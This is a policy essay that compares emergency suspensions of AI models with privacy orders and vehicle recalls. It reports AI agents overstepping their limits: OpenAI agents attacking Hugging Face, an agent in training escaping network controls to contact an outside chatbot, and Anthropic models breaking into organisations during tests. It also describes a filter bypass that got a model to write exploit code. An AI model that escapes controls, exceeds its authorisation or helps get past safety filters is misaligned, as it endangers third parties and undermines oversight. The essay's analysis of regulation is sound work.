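In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but did not say what for. Other officials gave different reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its talks with the company about the bypass and the export controls. But officials had already suspected that a South Korean telecommunications firm on Anthropic's access list had ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan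 cite. A source close to Anthropic told them that the government had asked the company several weeks earlier to cut off a telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic quickly did so. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

These explanations could all be true, but they call for different measures. A bypass calls for better filters on Fable 5, while a suspected intruder calls for a check on who is using Mythos. If the government needed time to protect its systems, it could have set an end date for the order. Because Lutnick left the specifics out of his letter, Anthropic could not tell what would get the order lifted.

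Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Amazon researchers found several vulnerabilities this way and, in one case, got the model to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5.

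The company had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was "way out of line". According to Fortune (2026), she and more than 125 other security leaders asked the White House to lift the restrictions, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders.

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, suspending Fable 5 removes almost none of the risk from that request. A better argument for the suspension was that Fable 5 had the hacking ability of Mythos 5 behind its filters, and a method that gets past the filters with a harmless request might also work with a dangerous one. If so, attackers might do damage before anyone had measured the problem. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may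 mean acting too late.

That argument supports a suspension of a few days while testers try the method on dangerous requests. The government has not published any such test. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He said that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments, and that other departments had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order was probably a false alarm about the bypass. Outsiders can't judge the suspicion about China, because the evidence for it is secret.

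### How wide the order was and how it ended

The order formally restricted only foreign nationals, but it cut off Americans too. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to stop the model altogether. If so, they never had to justify a general ban. If they did not foresee it, they took a product away from a very large number of Americans by mistake. Either way, the government could have taken a narrower measure by asking Anthropic to block every security-related request to Fable 5 while testers examined the bypass, and to leave Mythos 5 with the defenders it had already vetted. The ban on foreign employees could even have slowed the repair because, as Rozenshtein points out, it might have excluded some of the researchers needed.

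On 26 June Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported method in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

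Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion, so it is not neutral, but the omission is serious. The surface mining law upheld in *Hodel* at least guaranteed companies a prompt review. Four Members of Congress (2026), including the sponsors of two later bills, asked Lutnick on 18 June what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order.

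The order also affected companies that received no letter. Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until 9 July to release GPT-5.6 Sol generally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

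### Data regulators in Italy and Ireland

European data protection authorities had a firmer legal basis for their orders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets them restrict the use of personal data when a company breaks the rules, so they don't have to predict harm.

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that the company did not tell people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier a software fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details, so some harm to privacy had already occurred. The Garante's other objections did not depend on that harm.

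In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, which included a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

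The order was broad, cutting off every user in Italy, including adults who had read about the risks and wanted to continue. But OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do. In 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one of the ban's harmful effects. The output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by around half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery. This increase also shows how easily users can evade a national order against an online service.

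On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and whether the company stored it in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient, ordered an immediate restriction on the processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation. It had not shown that anyone had suffered harm, but it could act on the insufficient answer because the GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply.

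The order could not affect copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, because the company had published the weights ten days earlier and anyone in Italy could still run them. This hardly mattered for privacy, since a model running on a person's own computer does not have to send data to China. If the Garante had been worried about people using R1 for hacking, the order would have achieved very little.

In August 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court to suspend the social network X's use of European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. It applied under a section of Ireland's Data Protection Act that allows it to seek a suspension when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and on 4 September it made that commitment permanent. The alleged violation had already taken place,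 but the Commission did not have to show that anyone had lost money or suffered an injury.

This was the narrowest of the European measures, because it covered one set of data and left Grok online. X gave way within days of the application, which weakens the argument that going to a judge first is always too slow. But X had little reason to fight for a few months of posts, and an AI company facing the loss of its main product would probably resist for longer.

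These cases are an imperfect guide to handling catastrophic risk. A regulator can easily identify a breach of privacy law from a company's documents, but the breach has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Under the same rules, a regulator could suspend a harmless chatbot over a poor privacy notice but could not suspend a powerful hacking model that complied with privacy law.

### Tesla's two recalls in 2023

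The US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, obtained one recall of Tesla's driving software before any known injury and another after people had died.

In January 2023, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told Tesla that its "Full Self-Driving" test software could behave dangerously, such as by going straight from a turn-only lane or failing to stop completely at a stop sign. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about 363,000 cars in February. Its recall report listed 18 warranty claims that might be related and no known injuries or deaths. NHTSA could act without waiting for a crash because it was easy to see that the software broke traffic rules.

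The December recall covered about two million cars with Autosteer, a feature that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA had opened its investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles. The agency was concerned that the feature did too little to keep drivers attentive. The recall came 28 months later. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

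Tesla repaired both faults by sending new software to the cars. Owners could keep driving, so each recall was far less disruptive than grounding an aircraft or suspending a model. But a software update may not fix the problem. NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024, partly because cars with the December update had continued to crash. An AI regulator that lifts an order on condition that a company adds a new filter should likewise test the filter afterwards.

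| Action | Harm beforehand | Legal power | Evidence | Width | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None shown | Doubtful | A bypass of limited value to attackers; perhaps secret intelligence | Everyone, in practice | Lifted after 18 days |
| Italy against ChatGPT, March 2023 | A data leak | Clear | Missing privacy information and age checks | All users in Italy | Service restored after four weeks |
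| Italy against DeepSeek, January 2025 | None shown | Clear, if EU law applied | An inadequate reply | The online service in Italy | Investigation opened |
| Ireland against X, August 2024 | Alleged misuse of posts | Clear, through a court | X's own training practices | One set of data | Permanent promise from X |
| US recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", February 2023 | No known injuries | Clear | Unsafe driving at junctions | A software update | Tesla changed the software |
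| US recall of Tesla's Autosteer, December 2023 | Deaths | Clear | A record of crashes | A software update | New investigation of the remedy |

### Suing and investigating after the attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)), though this does not mean there were 80 cyberattacks. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

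California claims that OpenAI broke the law on unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants the court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be $200,000 for each defendant. Counting every misled user would produce a much larger sum.

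Bonta's suit against OpenAI has an advantage over the June order because it is based on an attack that happened, and OpenAI will be able to dispute his account of it before a judge imposes anything. Its disadvantage is that it came only after Hugging Face had been attacked.

The nuisance claim could still help regulators act before harm occurs. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put hospitals, power grids and banks at risk, although its agents are not accused of damaging any. If the court accepts that carelessly testing dangerous models is a nuisance because of the risk alone, California could bring the same claim against a developer whose agents have not yet attacked anyone. If the judge relies only on the completed attack, it will remain unclear whether risk alone is enough. No court had ruled by early December.

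The FTC is at an earlier stage. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation can uncover documents that no outsider has seen, but it does not restrict any model while it continues. To obtain an injunction, the agency would still have to show that a violation was happening or about to happen.

### When companies stop themselves

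OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped some of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

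On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past network controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. A few days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. By mid-November OpenAI was selling the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November, but it cited the need for stronger safeguards rather than a particular break-in.

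These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But most came after an agent had already escaped or attacked someone. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume. Outsiders know about the pauses because the companies or the press disclosed them, and nobody can count how often a company saw a similar warning sign and carried on.

A pause also does not restrain competitors, which can discourage a company from pausing. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

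In June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the company refused because it thought the evidence was weak. It may well have been right, but a company that was wrong about its own model could also refuse, and would probably be just as confident. An authority therefore needs the power to compel compliance mainly for cases where it and the developer disagree about the evidence.

### What so few cases can show

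An observer can judge how an authority used its power without knowing what would have happened if it had not acted. The June order had weak legal support and was too broad, whether or not Fable 5 was dangerous. Whether the order prevented an attack is much harder to establish.

No attack takes place after an effective suspension, whether the model was dangerous or harmless. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely under both hypotheses does not change their probabilities. If an official thought on 12 June that there was a 10% chance Fable 5 was dangerous, 18 days without an attack while the model was switched off should have left that estimate at 10%. Safe use since July is evidence about the version with the new filter, but much weaker evidence about the version the government stopped.

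The small number of cases also limits what they can show. Excluding the Autosteer recall, five of the actions in the table came before any known physical injury. Even proof that all five were false alarms would not show that nearly all such actions are, because if the false alarm rate were only 55%, five actions chosen at random would all be false alarms about 5% of the time. The five are also not a random sample. They involve different dangers and laws, and the public may never hear of a quiet request that a company accepts.

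Authorities could learn more by testing the stopped version after the emergency. They could require the developer to keep a secure copy of the model and its original safeguards, and let independent testers try the reported bypass on requests that only a very capable model can answer. If the testers obtained working attacks that weaker models could not produce, the suspension would look much better justified. If they found nothing new after a serious attempt, the suspension was probably a false alarm. Officials still would not know whether anyone would have carried out such an attack, but both sides could check the test result instead of arguing about a phone call.
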